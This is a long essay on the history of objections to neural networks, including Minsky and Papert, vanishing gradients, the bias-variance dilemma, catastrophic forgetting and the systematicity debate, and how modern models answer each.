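*Perceptrons* probably discouraged newcomers to neural networks and gave people who already doubted the approach a respectable reason, but the field had problems before the book came out in 1969. Several groups had tried and failed to train more than one layer, and the Stanford Research Institute team that had built neural network machines had moved on to a symbolic robot by the mid-1960s. Rosenblatt's death in 1971 left the approach without its best-known advocate. In 1988, Papert partly accepted the popular story that the book ended neural network research for over a decade.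 He admitted that there was some hostility behind the research in the book, and that he and Minsky had wanted to stop money and effort going into what they thought were misguided applications.

Bottou (2017), in *Foreword (Perceptrons. Reissue of the 1988 expanded edition)*, calls this "the wrong question". Léon Bottou, a machine-learning researcher who helped make stochastic gradient descent a standard method, thinks it more useful to ask what Minsky and Papert understood that was missing from neural network research in the 1960s and 1980s, and is probably still missing. His earlier talk, *Perceptrons Revisited* (2015), emphasised that a perceptron is a machine and not an algorithm. It also discussed building on the work of others, which its outline now links to foundation models, large networks that people train once and then adapt to many tasks. Neural networks of the 1980s were usually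 trained from scratch for each new task, whereas programmers could reuse other people's code. If Minsky and Papert saw that neural networks lacked this kind of reuse, deep learning has since supplied much of it.

Liu is much harsher, concluding in *The Perceptron Controversy*, a companion to his account of the book's mathematics, that experience has disproved nearly all the predictions in the epilogue. He is right about the predictions. Local minima became less of a problem in larger networks, weights stayed small, noise was manageable, and uniform networks grew enormously. But he gives too little credit to Minsky and Papert's demand for a theory of which tasks gradient descent can learn. The results on parity, staircases and chain of thought are parts of such a theory, and they began with the difficulty that Minsky and Papert had identified.

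Minsky and Papert's attitude to experiments did them more harm than their mathematics. Near the end of *Perceptrons* (1969), an imaginary reader asks why they proved all those theorems, and whether they could have just taken a perceptron and seen if it recognised connected figures. They answer "No." That was good advice for an exact claim about a simple machine, since no number of trials can show that a task is impossible. But no theorem established how well large networks would do on photographs and text, and the only way to find out was to train some.

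## Which objections to the way neural networks learn still stand?

Between 1989 and 1994, people who worked on neural networks or the statistics of learning raised three more objections. In 1991 Sepp Hochreiter, a student in Munich, worked out why networks have trouble learning from events far back in a sequence. The statistician Stuart Geman and two colleagues argued that hard tasks would require more training examples than anyone could collect. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found that a network can lose nearly everything it has learned when it learns something new.

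Neural networks still tend to lose what they learned earlier when they are trained on something new, as McCloskey and Cohen found, and developers of language models mostly work around this problem. Engineers have largely fixed the vanishing gradients that Hochreiter identified, which made deep networks hard to train. Geman's group was right that learning from examples takes a lot of data, but wrong that the amount would be impractical.

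### A product that shrinks to nothing

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a state, a set of numbers that it updates from the previous state and the new item. To learn that something at step 1 matters at step 101, back-propagation must carry the error back through 100 updates. Each update multiplies the error by a factor, which is the weight of the connection times the slope of the unit's response (how much its output changes when its input changes a little). If the factor is always 0.9, only 0.9¹⁰⁰ of the error arrives, or about 0.00003. If it is 1.1, the error grows nearly 14,000-fold and training becomes unstable. A real network adds up many such products, but the sum usually shrinks or grows in the same way.

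The shrinking is called the vanishing gradient. The weights still change, but almost entirely in response to recent items, so the network learns short-range patterns but misses long-range ones.

In *Long Short-Term Memory* (1996), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber explained why the obvious fixes fail. Many units at the time had an S-shaped response curve with a maximum slope of 0.25, so any weight below 4 gives a factor below 1. Larger weights don't help, because they push the unit towards the flat ends of the curve, where the slope shrinks faster than the weight grows. A higher learning rate doesn't help either, because it magnifies the effects of recent and distant items equally.

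Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) proved in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* that any network storing information in stable states is either sensitive to noise or hard to train by gradient descent. For example, a unit that feeds its output back to itself with a weight of 2, through the function tanh, which keeps its output between −1 and 1, settles near 0.96 or −0.96 when left alone, so its sign can store one bit. Each step multiplies a small disturbance by about 0.17, so noise soon dies out and the memory is robust. But each step also multiplies the error travelling backward during training by about 0.17, and after ten steps less than two parts in a hundred million remain. When they trained a single unit to hold one bit, training almost always failed on long sequences.

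### Three ways to protect the path

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's remedy was a memory cell that carries its content from one step to the next with a factor of exactly 1:

new content = old content + input gate × new input

Since 1¹⁰⁰ is 1, the error can travel back through the cell without shrinking. A cell that added in everything it received would soon fill with noise, so the network learns when to open an input gate, a unit with an output between 0 and 1. An output gate controls when the rest of the network can read the cell. This design avoids the conflict that Bengio and colleagues had found, because the input gate keeps noise out and the cell doesn't need a stable state to fall back to. In tests it bridged gaps of more than 1,000 steps, and by the mid-2010s networks of this kind (LSTMs) were standard in speech recognition and translation.

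Networks with many layers have a similar problem, because the error passes back through every layer. Residual connections, which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2015, add each block's input to its output:

output = x + F(x)

The factor is now 1 plus the slope of F, so a block that changes its input only slightly has a factor close to 1. Engineers could then train networks with hundreds of layers. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives a proof that the product cannot vanish because each factor is at least 1 (strictly, the identity matrix). That claim is too strong, since the factor is 0.5 if the slope of F is −0.5.

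*Review Residuals* (2026) reports a case where this happened. The researchers first used a gate that blended a layer's input with its update, (1 − r) × input + r × update, with r near one half. Each layer therefore passed on only about half of the signal. The design did well in shallow networks, but networks with 40 and 48 layers never learned, whatever the learning rate. Half to the power 40 is about one trillionth. When the researchers added the gated update to the whole input instead, training was stable at every depth they tried. The experiment is good evidence for Hochreiter's explanation, since the failure appeared when the factor fell to a half and went away when it returned to about 1. (Researchers still disagree about what else residual connections do. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) lists several theories, one of which is that they create many short paths for the gradient.)

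Attention lets a transformer draw on a word 100 places back in a single step, where a recurrent network needs 100. In the mid-1990s, El Hihi and Bengio proposed a milder way to shorten this path in *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies*. They blamed the difficulty of learning long-term dependencies on "too many products" and added slowly changing units to a recurrent network, so that some paths from past to present involved few transformations. This reduced errors on sequences of up to 100 steps.

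A model that uses attention has to keep a record of every earlier word, and in the standard design the computation grows with the square of the text's length, so researchers still work on recurrent networks. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that LSTMs struggle with very long sequences in practice, and *The RNN Homunculus* (2026) describes newer designs such as Mamba, whose computation grows only in proportion to length.

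Researchers are now working on a related problem, dilution. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running sum, and later layers see only the sum. According to *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026), this makes it hard for deep layers to pick out an early layer's result. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) builds on a method from the developers of the Kimi models that lets each layer attend to the separate outputs of earlier layers, much as a transformer attends to earlier words.

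Hochreiter was right about both the failure and its cause, and the remedy he and Schmidhuber proposed worked. Bengio and colleagues were also right about the cause, but they went on to test alternatives to gradient descent, which the field turned out not to need. Engineers kept the learning rule and changed the network. They could do this because the critique identified a number that a designer can measure and adjust, the factor that scales the gradient at each step. Pinker's complaint about a "uniform tangle" of neurons identified no comparable quantity.

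### The price of knowing nothing in advance

The critique by Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, applies to every method that learns from examples. They considered what would happen if somebody trained the same method many times, each time on a different random set of examples. For any given input, the average squared error splits into two parts:

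average error = (average prediction − right answer)² + average of (prediction − average prediction)²

The first part is the bias (strictly, its square), which measures how far off the method is on average. The second is the variance, which measures how much its answer depends on the examples it happened to get. Suppose the right answer is 10, and the method predicts 7 after one training set and 11 after another. The average prediction is 9, so the bias part is 1 and the variance is 4. The errors themselves are 3 and 1, and the average of their squares is 5, which is the sum of the two parts. (If the right answer is itself partly random, that adds a third part that no method can remove.)

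A rigid method, such as one that can only draw straight lines, has high bias because it can't fit a curve however many examples it gets. A flexible method can fit almost anything, including chance patterns in its training set, so it has high variance. Geman and colleagues showed the trade-off by training small networks on 100 examples to tell which side of a wavy line a point was on. The best network had 15 hidden units when the labels were always right, but only one when points near the line were sometimes mislabeled.

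They then applied this to the connectionists' hope that a general network could learn anything from scratch. Such a network has to be flexible, so it will have high variance, and the only way to reduce the variance while keeping the network flexible is to add examples. For a task such as reading any handwritten character in any style and lighting, they wrote, a sufficiently large training set "exists only in theory". Faster computers would not make up for the missing examples. They concluded that designers had to build the important structure in. They pointed out that children often remember a new word after hearing it once or twice, which seemed to have little to do with statistics.

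They also tested their advice on handwritten digits. One of their programs recognised a digit by finding the most similar stored examples. It did about as well as a neural network when it measured similarity by counting the pixels that differed, and made far fewer mistakes when it measured how far one digit had to be bent and stretched to match the other. The second measure builds in the fact that a slightly slanted 7 is still a 7, which the other methods had to learn from examples.

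### The second descent

In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a curve they called double descent. As a model grows, its error on new examples falls, then rises to a peak around the size at which it can just fit every training example, and then falls again. Many people had taken the bias-variance trade-off to mean that enlarging a network helps up to a point and then hurts. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found the same pattern in deep networks, and *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) reports that they found it with longer training as well as with larger models.

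At the peak in test error, the model has barely enough freedom to fit its examples, errors included, so essentially one fit is available, and its predictions may swing wildly between examples. A much larger model can fit the same examples in many ways. Gradient descent that starts from small weights tends to find a fit whose weights are still small, which usually gives smoother predictions.

*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) gives a formula for a simple linear model with more weights than examples. If γ is the number of weights per example, the bias part is S × (1 − 1/γ) and the variance is N / (γ − 1), where S is the strength of the true pattern and N is the amount of noise. With S = 4 and N = 1:

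| Weights per example | Bias part | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.36 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 0.11 | 3.7 |

The variance falls sharply as the model grows, which the usual reading of the trade-off did not predict. The bias rises, because the examples determine a smaller share of the weights and the method leaves the rest at zero. In this case the model with two weights per example does better than the one with ten. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes both points in general terms. Double descent shows that variance doesn't always increase with size. It doesn't contradict the decomposition, which is a mathematical identity, or mean that larger models always do better.

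Researchers disagree about how surprising double descent was. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it back about three decades before Belkin's paper and shows it in a linear model, so it is neither recent nor specific to neural networks. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) finds it in Bayesian statistics too. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) questions its practical importance, since it generally doesn't appear when researchers scale up language models. One reason may be that developers stop training early, which removes the peak.

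Geman and colleagues may have seen a hint of variance falling again in large enough networks. In their handwriting experiments, variance dipped for the largest networks, which they attributed to complications in training. Their largest network had 24 hidden units and about 6,400 weights but only 200 training examples, so it was big enough for variance to fall again. But they had stopped training early and ran that network only 10 times instead of the usual 50, so the dip could have other causes.

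More importantly, language models mostly don't have more weights than examples. DeepMind's Chinchilla, for example, trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 for every weight. It avoided high variance by using an enormous number of examples, as Geman and colleagues said a general method would have to.

### Did the appetite for data prove them right?

Children learn to speak from fewer than about 100 million words. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much. The comparison is not quite fair to the models, because they learn dozens of languages and a good deal of law, medicine and programming from the same text, while children also see and touch what people are talking about and are born with brain structure that evolved. In the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, researchers train models on 100 million words or fewer. Some entries have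 done about as well on grammar tests as models trained on far more text. Learning grammar therefore seems to need much less data than the totals suggest, and learning about the world probably accounts for much of the rest.

Still, the gap is large, as Geman and colleagues predicted. But they underestimated how much data would become available. They accepted that a flexible method made sense for judging loan applications, since a lender has thousands of past loans and only about 20 facts about each applicant. They called this circumstance "rather uncommon", but the internet later made it common for text and pictures.

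Early critics were also right that built-in structure and data can substitute for each other. For example, transformers without convolution match convolutional networks only when they train on enough images. The advice to design the right structure therefore still makes sense where examples are hard to collect, as with robot hands.

Since GPT-3 in 2020, language models have been able to read the definition of an invented word and immediately use it correctly in a sentence, without any change to their weights. Geman and colleagues were right that such one-shot learning needs strong prior structure, but they expected a designer to supply it, whereas the models got it from earlier training. Learning a first language from scratch still takes an enormous amount of training.

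### Learning the twos and losing the ones

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes an experiment that McCloskey and Cohen published in 1989. They trained a network by back-propagation on the 17 sums that involve adding 1, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it got them all right. Then they trained it only on the 17 sums that involve adding 2. Its score on the first set fell from 100 to 20 per cent within five rounds of the new training, to 1 per cent after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People forget much more gradually. In a 1959 experiment, volunteers who had learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", slowly forgot the old pairs as they learned new adjectives for the same syllables.

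A network trained on a new task can forget an old one because it stores both in the same weights. Take a single unit that adds up two inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Task A is to output 1 when both inputs are 1, and the unit has learned it with weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Task B is to output 0 when only the first input is 1. Training on B alone pushes the first weight down to 0 and leaves the second unchanged, because the second input is 0. The unit now wrongly outputs 0.5 on task A. Weights of 0 and 1 would be right for both tasks, and the unit reaches them if training alternates between A and B.

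The example also shows why the problem is hard to avoid by design. If task A had used only the second input, learning B would have done no damage. French proposed representing each item with only a few active units, so that items overlap less. This reduced forgetting as long as there weren't too many items, but it also weakened generalisation, because a network generalises by treating similar items alike, which depends on overlap.

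Other remedies changed what the network trained on. Rehearsal mixes old examples in with the new ones. Anthony Robins showed in 1995 that if the old examples are no longer available, the trainer can feed the network random inputs before the new training starts, record its outputs, and mix these input-output pairs in with the new examples. The pairs work less well than real examples but still preserve much of what the network had learned. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* describes a third approach, in which the network first trains on a large body of similar material. French reports that this eliminated catastrophic forgetting in subjects with a lot of regular structure. New items then resemble old ones and require only small changes to the network.

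### Learning with the weights fixed

Developers of language models use versions of all these remedies. They shuffle the training text so that French, chemistry and Python are mixed together, which amounts to rehearsal on a huge scale. When they train a finished model further, they usually mix in older kinds of material. Pretraining also helps, as it did in the 1990s. In 2022 Vinay Ramasesh and colleagues found that large networks pretrained on broad data forgot much less than small ones or ones trained from scratch.

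Developers usually fix a model's weights at release, so the model doesn't keep learning from its work. They put new information in the text the model reads, or in documents, notes and saved skills that an agent can look up. They can also train a small set of extra weights for one customer or task without changing the originals. Every few months they release a new model trained on more recent material.

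These workarounds help a lot, and they can't cause catastrophic forgetting because they leave the original weights unchanged. But a note helps only if the agent finds it and has room to read it, and rereading notes doesn't make an agent more skilled the way a year in a job does for a person. This is largely why Sutton wants agents that learn from their own experience.

Updating a model's weights without damaging what it already knows remains difficult. In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model a set of new facts, then tested it on unrelated questions it could previously answer. Ordinary further training cut its score by 89 per cent. Training only a small set of extra weights, which many people had hoped would be safe, cut it by 71 per cent. They then used a model with a large table of memory entries, where each piece of text activates only a few, and changed only the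 entries that the new facts used far more than other text did. The score fell by 11 per cent, and the model learned the new facts equally well. This method is close to French's idea from the early 1990s, but in a model large enough to keep facts apart without losing its ability to generalise.

Neural networks can also lose the ability to learn, a problem McCloskey and Cohen didn't report. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on long series of tasks and found that they gradually got worse at learning new ones, until they did no better than a single-layer network. Resetting a few little-used units at regular intervals prevented this. A system that learns for years therefore needs to preserve its ability to learn as well as its old knowledge.

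One of the most promising results of 2026 came from a method that resembles Robins's invented examples. In January, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues showed a model a worked example of a new task, had it answer with the example in view, and trained the same model to answer that way without the example. Because the model learns from its own way of answering, this training disturbs older abilities less than copying someone else's answers does. The model learned several skills one after another without getting worse at the earlier ones. The series was short, though, and a useful assistant would have to do the same over thousands of lessons.

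## Can neural networks combine ideas systematically?

The objections of Hochreiter, Geman and McCloskey were about learning. The best-known objection of the period would apply even to a network that had learned its examples perfectly. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They called this property systematicity and argued that symbolic AI explains it and connectionism does not.

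### Four sentences and a list

A tourist can memorise the phrase-book entry for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but nobody knows their native language this way. (Vocabulary is different, since a person can know the word "cat" but not "conifer".) Fodor and Pylyshyn believed that thought in general, including animal thought, resembles a native language rather than a memorised phrase book. They were willing to bet that an animal able to pick out the picture with the square larger than the triangle could also learn to pick out the one with the triangle larger.

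In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Michael Goodale and Salvador Mascarenhas give the example of a language whose only sentences are aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. If a is Ann, b is Bill and R is "admires", aRb means Ann admires Bill and bRa means Bill admires Ann.

A mind could store this language as a lookup table with an entry for each whole sentence. For a language this small, that is probably the most efficient way, and the mind would never make a mistake. But a table could hold any of the 16 possible subsets of the four sentences, and one with aRb but not bRa is as easy to build as one with both. So if every speaker we meet knows all four sentences, the table doesn't explain why.

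A symbolic system stores the names a and b, the relation R, and a rule that any name followed by R and then any name is a sentence. The rule allows all four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A speaker would lack bRa only if someone added a rule forbidding it.

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that connectionist networks were lists in this sense. A network of the time might have one unit, or one pattern across a group of units, that stood for "a loves b", with no parts that matched the parts of that label. A designer could therefore build a network that infers "John went to the store" from "John, Mary and Susan went to the store" but not from "John and Mary went to the store". They expected such gaps, which people don't have, to be normal in any network without structured representations.

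A connectionist could decide to build only networks that have a bRa unit whenever they have an aRb unit. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that anyone who says brains are networks must still explain how nature produces only the systematic ones, and the only mechanism they knew of was a symbolic system. They had no objection to a network that implements a symbolic system, as a computer's circuits implement a program, but they held that the symbolic system would then be the theory of the mind and the network only a theory of its wiring.

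*Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) presents this as a dilemma for connectionists. If their networks merely associate unstructured representations, they can't explain much of thinking. If the representations have structure, the networks only show how thinking is implemented.

People often confuse the claim that neural networks cannot behave systematically with the claim that their design does not explain systematic behaviour when it occurs. Fodor and Pylyshyn held the second claim, but held the first only for networks that don't implement a symbolic system. A good test score is evidence against the first claim but little evidence against the second, because a lookup table containing the answers would also score perfectly.

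### Smolensky adds up products

The connectionist Paul Smolensky offered a way for a network to represent structure. Suppose a network represents "Ann admires Bill" by switching on its patterns for Ann and Bill at the same time. It would then represent "Bill admires Ann" in exactly the same way. In *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, Smolensky proposed giving each role in the sentence its own pattern, as well as each person, and binding a person to a role by multiplying their patterns.

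Let Ann be the pattern (1, 2) and Bill the pattern (3, 1). Let the role of subject be (1, 1) and the role of object (1, −1). To bind Ann to the subject role, multiply each of her numbers by each of the role's numbers, which gives 1, 1, 2, 2. Do the same for Bill as object and add the results. (The verb would have a role of its own, omitted here.)

| | Ann admires Bill | Bill admires Ann |
|---|---|---|
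| Subject bound to its role | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 1, 1 |
| Object bound to its role | 3, −3, 1, −1 | 1, −1, 2, −2 |
| Sum, which the network stores | 4, −2, 3, 1 | 4, 2, 3, −1 |

The two sentences now have different patterns, and the network can recover who did what. Adding the numbers in each pair and halving the result gives the subject of the first sentence, since (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which is Ann. Subtracting the second number from the first and halving the result gives the object, 3 and 1, which is Bill. No single unit stands for Ann or for the subject, because every unit helps to represent both people. If the patterns for the roles are different enough, the bindings don't get mixed up, and the representation becomes gradually less reliable as a sentence grows instead of hitting a fixed limit.

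Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, defended the connectionists with an argument and an experiment. Fodor and Pylyshyn had started with networks that use one unit per concept and said that spreading a concept over many units made no difference. Chalmers argued that this reasoning would also rule out networks that implement a symbolic system, which everyone agrees can be systematic, so something must be wrong with the step to spread-out representations. He thought the mistake was to assume that a concept always has the same pattern in the same place, whereas in Smolensky's scheme Ann's contribution changes with her role.

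Chalmers used sentences such as "John loves Michael", with five possible words in each position, which makes 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones. One network learned to compress each sentence into 13 numbers. A second network learned to turn the numbers for an active sentence into the numbers for its passive, without first recovering the words. It trained on 75 pairs and then got all 50 of the remaining sentences right. A table of memorised pairs would have done no better than guessing on those 50. The test was mild, though, because the second network had trained on more than half of the possible sentences and the first had trained on all of them. Chalmers admitted that people need far less exposure.

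Fodor and Brian McLaughlin had already answered this in 1990. They said connectionists had to show how systematicity could be a law, not just that it was possible. Smolensky could wire up a network that represents bRa whenever it represents aRb, but he could just as easily wire up one that doesn't. Chalmers replied that the same is true of the brain, which would not be systematic if it were wired differently. The important question was whether a system reliably becomes systematic when it develops in ordinary conditions, and nobody yet understood development well enough to answer it.

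After that the two sides mostly repeated themselves. *On being systematically connectionist* reported that no major supporter of the symbolic view had conceded in print that connectionists had explained systematicity. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, still argued that Smolensky's solution didn't work. The more useful research of the decade compared networks with people. Phillips and Halford found that two widely used kinds of network generalised less well than human volunteers on tasks that depend purely on structure, and that networks using tensor products overcame the limitation. So the ordinary networks of the time did fall short, as Fodor and Pylyshyn would have expected, but Smolensky's tensor products fixed the problem within neural networks.

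### Marcus and the odd numbers

The psychologist Gary Marcus turned the argument into a testable prediction. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998) and his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he argued that standard networks could generalise to new cases that resembled their training examples but not to cases outside the range of those examples.

His simplest demonstration was a copying task. A network is trained to output the same binary number it receives, but all the training examples are even numbers, such as 1010 and 0110, so they end in 0. When then given the odd number 1111, the network tends to answer 1110, while people who have seen the same examples usually answer 1111.

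Gradient descent makes this almost unavoidable because it never changes a weight whose input is 0. The last input is 0 in every training example, so the weights from it never change. The last output's target is also 0 in every example, so that output only learns to stay at 0. The other outputs learn to copy their inputs, but they have separate weights, so what they learn doesn't transfer to the last output.

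A network with one input unit that holds the whole number, one output unit, and a connecting weight of 1 will copy any number, even one a thousand times larger than any it trained on. Marcus accepted this, but said that such a unit is a variable, a container that can hold any value, and that the weight is an operation on the variable. The network works because its designer has built in a piece of symbol manipulation, which is a practical version of the second half of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma.

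Marcus also had evidence that people use variables very early in life. In 1999 he and his colleagues played seven-month-old babies strings of syllables that followed one pattern, such as "ga ti ga", where the first and third syllables match. They then played strings made entirely of new syllables. The babies paid more attention when the pattern changed to one like "wo fe fe". They could not have relied on the particular sounds, so Marcus concluded that they had learned how the first and third items relate, whatever those items were.

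Marcus was right about the networks he tested and why they failed. Unlike them, a transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text, so whatever it learns about copying in one place is available everywhere. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described a mechanism they called an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies the word that came after it. It works even on random strings, where knowledge of language can't help. Attention lets a network learn to treat a position in the text as a variable that can hold any word, although nobody designed it to do so.

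### Coloured discs

In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published a paper in Nature that claimed to have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn. They gave volunteers, and then a small transformer, a set of invented words with their meanings as rows of coloured discs. Some words named a colour. Others did something to the words around them. "Thrice" repeats the colour before it three times, "surround" puts the colour on its left at both ends of the colour on its right, and "after" swaps the two parts on either side of it. (The real words were nonsense syllables such as "dax" and "fep", so people had to work all this out from examples.)

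If we write the colours in English, the query

green surround red after red thrice

breaks into "green surround red", which gives green, red, green, and "red thrice", which gives red, red, red. "After" puts the second part first, so the answer is red, red, red, green, red, green. To make sure that a network could not rely on familiar combinations, one colour word appeared in the examples only on its own, and the query then used it with the other words.

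Lake and Baroni trained the transformer on 100,000 small languages of this kind, each with different words, colours and rules. Each language came as one string containing the examples and the query, so the network had to learn how to work out a new language from its examples. They called this meta-learning for compositionality. The network's weights stayed fixed during the test. On a new set of languages, people gave the exact right answer about 81 per cent of the time, the network about 82 per cent and GPT-4 58 per cent. The network made some of the same kinds of mistake as people. A version trained only on correct answers, without human mistakes to imitate, seemed perfectly systematic.

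Goodale and Mascarenhas took the version that seemed perfect and changed only the query. They generated 100 query strings and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The network got 51 of the strings right every time, 24 right some of the time, and 25 wrong every time. Its answer to the query above was right for 1,993 of 4,320 assignments, even though it had succeeded with a query that differed only in the first word.

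The network's score also depended on the colours used, which should not happen if it had learned rules. On that query, it scored 62 per cent when the colour held out of the examples was green and 16 per cent when the colour was yellow. Shuffling the order of the examples raised the score for yellow to 41 per cent.

The failures on length look most like Marcus's. In training, the meaning of a function word was always between 2 and 8 discs long. The network could learn from examples that a word meant "repeat four times" or "repeat seven times", but not "repeat nine times" or "repeat once", which is just copying. Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained new versions without any rules of length 4. These could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, although their training included many rules of lengths 3 and 5. This failure is worse than the one on odd numbers, because four lies inside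 the training range.

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) re-examined the original test and found that, if one ignores which word means what, 179 of its 200 languages combined rules that had already occurred together in training. So even the good results may have depended partly on recognising familiar combinations. They also ran each query ten times and found languages on which the network did badly, with 41 per cent right in the worst case. In that language, the word for "twice" appeared in only one example, where it followed the word for "thrice" and the result was six discs. People can work out that the word doubles the three discs to make six, but the network often treated it as another word for "thrice".

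Some of the wrong answers are more reasonable than they look. The little languages have no stated order for applying their rules, so "green surround red after red thrice" can also be read with "green" surrounding everything else. A network that always used this second reading would be systematic but would score zero. The ambiguity doesn't explain the mistakes with colours or the missing fours. Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on their new queries, but they strongly suspect that people would do better, and they are very likely right about the rule of four.

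So this network does not behave systematically, and its training doesn't guarantee that it will. It is also tiny, with about 1.4 million weights, and was trained only on strings of invented words and colours. Goodale and Mascarenhas conclude much more broadly that current networks with generic designs neither behave systematically nor explain systematicity. Woydt and colleagues say something similar about neural networks as a whole. The claim that current networks don't behave systematically needs evidence from much larger systems.

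### What large models can do

The ARC-AGI tests, which grew out of work by François Chollet, measure much the same ability as Lake and Baroni's task. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Many puzzles require several interacting rules. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent.

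ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small interactive environments, where the player has to discover what the actions do. When it came out in March 2026, people could solve all the environments and the leading models scored under 1 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent with the standard set-up.

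Mathematics is a harder test, because nobody can train a model on a proof that does not exist yet. In November 2026, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A long new proof applies general rules to particular objects many times, in a combination that has not appeared before. A system with random gaps in its reasoning would have great trouble finding one.

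These results contradict the claim that neural networks can't behave systematically, at least if the claim means that they can't do so well enough for demanding intellectual work. The behaviour may still have gaps. Developers choose the best of many attempts, so a successful proof is weak evidence of how often the model goes wrong.

One well-known gap looks very much like Fodor and Pylyshyn's example. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents. It could name the parent 79 per cent of the time but, given the parent's name, could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. They also showed that models trained on new facts in one direction failed to learn them in the other. Yet the model can understand both facts, as a person can, and it easily infers the second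 when the first is in front of it. People have a milder form of the same problem, which is why it is hard to say the alphabet backwards. The gap is in recall, whereas systematicity was about what a system can think.

### Variables that nobody installed

Yukang Yang, Taylor Webb and colleagues (2025) looked inside a language model to see how it does this, using a version of Marcus's test for babies. They prompted the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 with sequences of randomly chosen words in one of two patterns, ABA or ABB, and asked it to complete a new sequence. They then copied the activity of individual attention heads from a run with one pattern into a run with the other to see which heads changed the answer.

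The heads that mattered worked in three stages. Heads in the early layers compared words and marked each one as an A or a B, according to whether it matched another word in its sequence. Heads in the middle layers used the marks from the earlier examples to predict the next mark. Heads in the later layers then found the word with that mark in the current sequence and produced it. The middle stage worked on the marks rather than the words, so it is close to what Marcus meant by an operation on variables.

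Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt (2023) studied something closer to Smolensky's problem. If a text says that Alice lives in France and Bob lives in Thailand, the model has to keep track of who lives where. They found that it attaches matching tags to its representations of Alice and France, and another matching pair to those of Bob and Thailand. When they swapped the tags, the model answered as though Alice lived in Thailand. The model adds these tags, whereas Smolensky's method multiplies, but they also bind a person to a role while leaving the person's own representation intact.

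If trained networks turn out to contain variables and bindings, they implement something like a symbolic system, as Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed they must in the second half of their dilemma. This partly vindicates their argument. These models do seem to be systematic because their representations are structured, and an account that mentioned only weights and activity would miss that structure.

This outcome is still interesting, although the dilemma was supposed to make it uninteresting. Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed that the symbolic theory would come first and that engineers would then find a way to run it on a network. Here gradient descent produced the mechanisms without anyone designing them, as it produced the specialised neurons that Han and colleagues described, and researchers discovered them afterwards. The result also differs from a classical system. The same model uses loose associations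 alongside its variables, and it lost 46 points when the colour was yellow instead of green, which would not happen with a symbolic program.

### Does the design explain anything?

The claim about explanation is harder to test. Goodale and Mascarenhas are right that scores can't provide the answer, but a network's design and training can, because together they give some reason to expect the network to be systematic.

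The transformer's design helps with a problem that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised in a proposal by Hinton, which treated "John as the one who loves" and "John as the one loved" as separate features with nothing in common. A transformer starts with the same list of numbers for "John" wherever the name occurs, adds information about its position, and processes it with the same weights. What it learns about John in one role is therefore available, at least initially, in the other.

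The number of possible sentences also favours systematic networks. A table works well for storing four sentences, but with 1,000 names and 100 relations there are 1,000 × 1,000 × 100 = 100 million sentences of the form aRb, and a table needs an entry for each. A system that stores the parts needs only 1,100 entries and a rule for combining them. A network that has to predict text on every subject has no room for the table and seldom encounters the same sentence twice, so training favours solutions that use the parts. This explains why systematic networks tend to develop even if designers don't commit to building only those, which is the kind of account Chalmers said in 1993 was missing.

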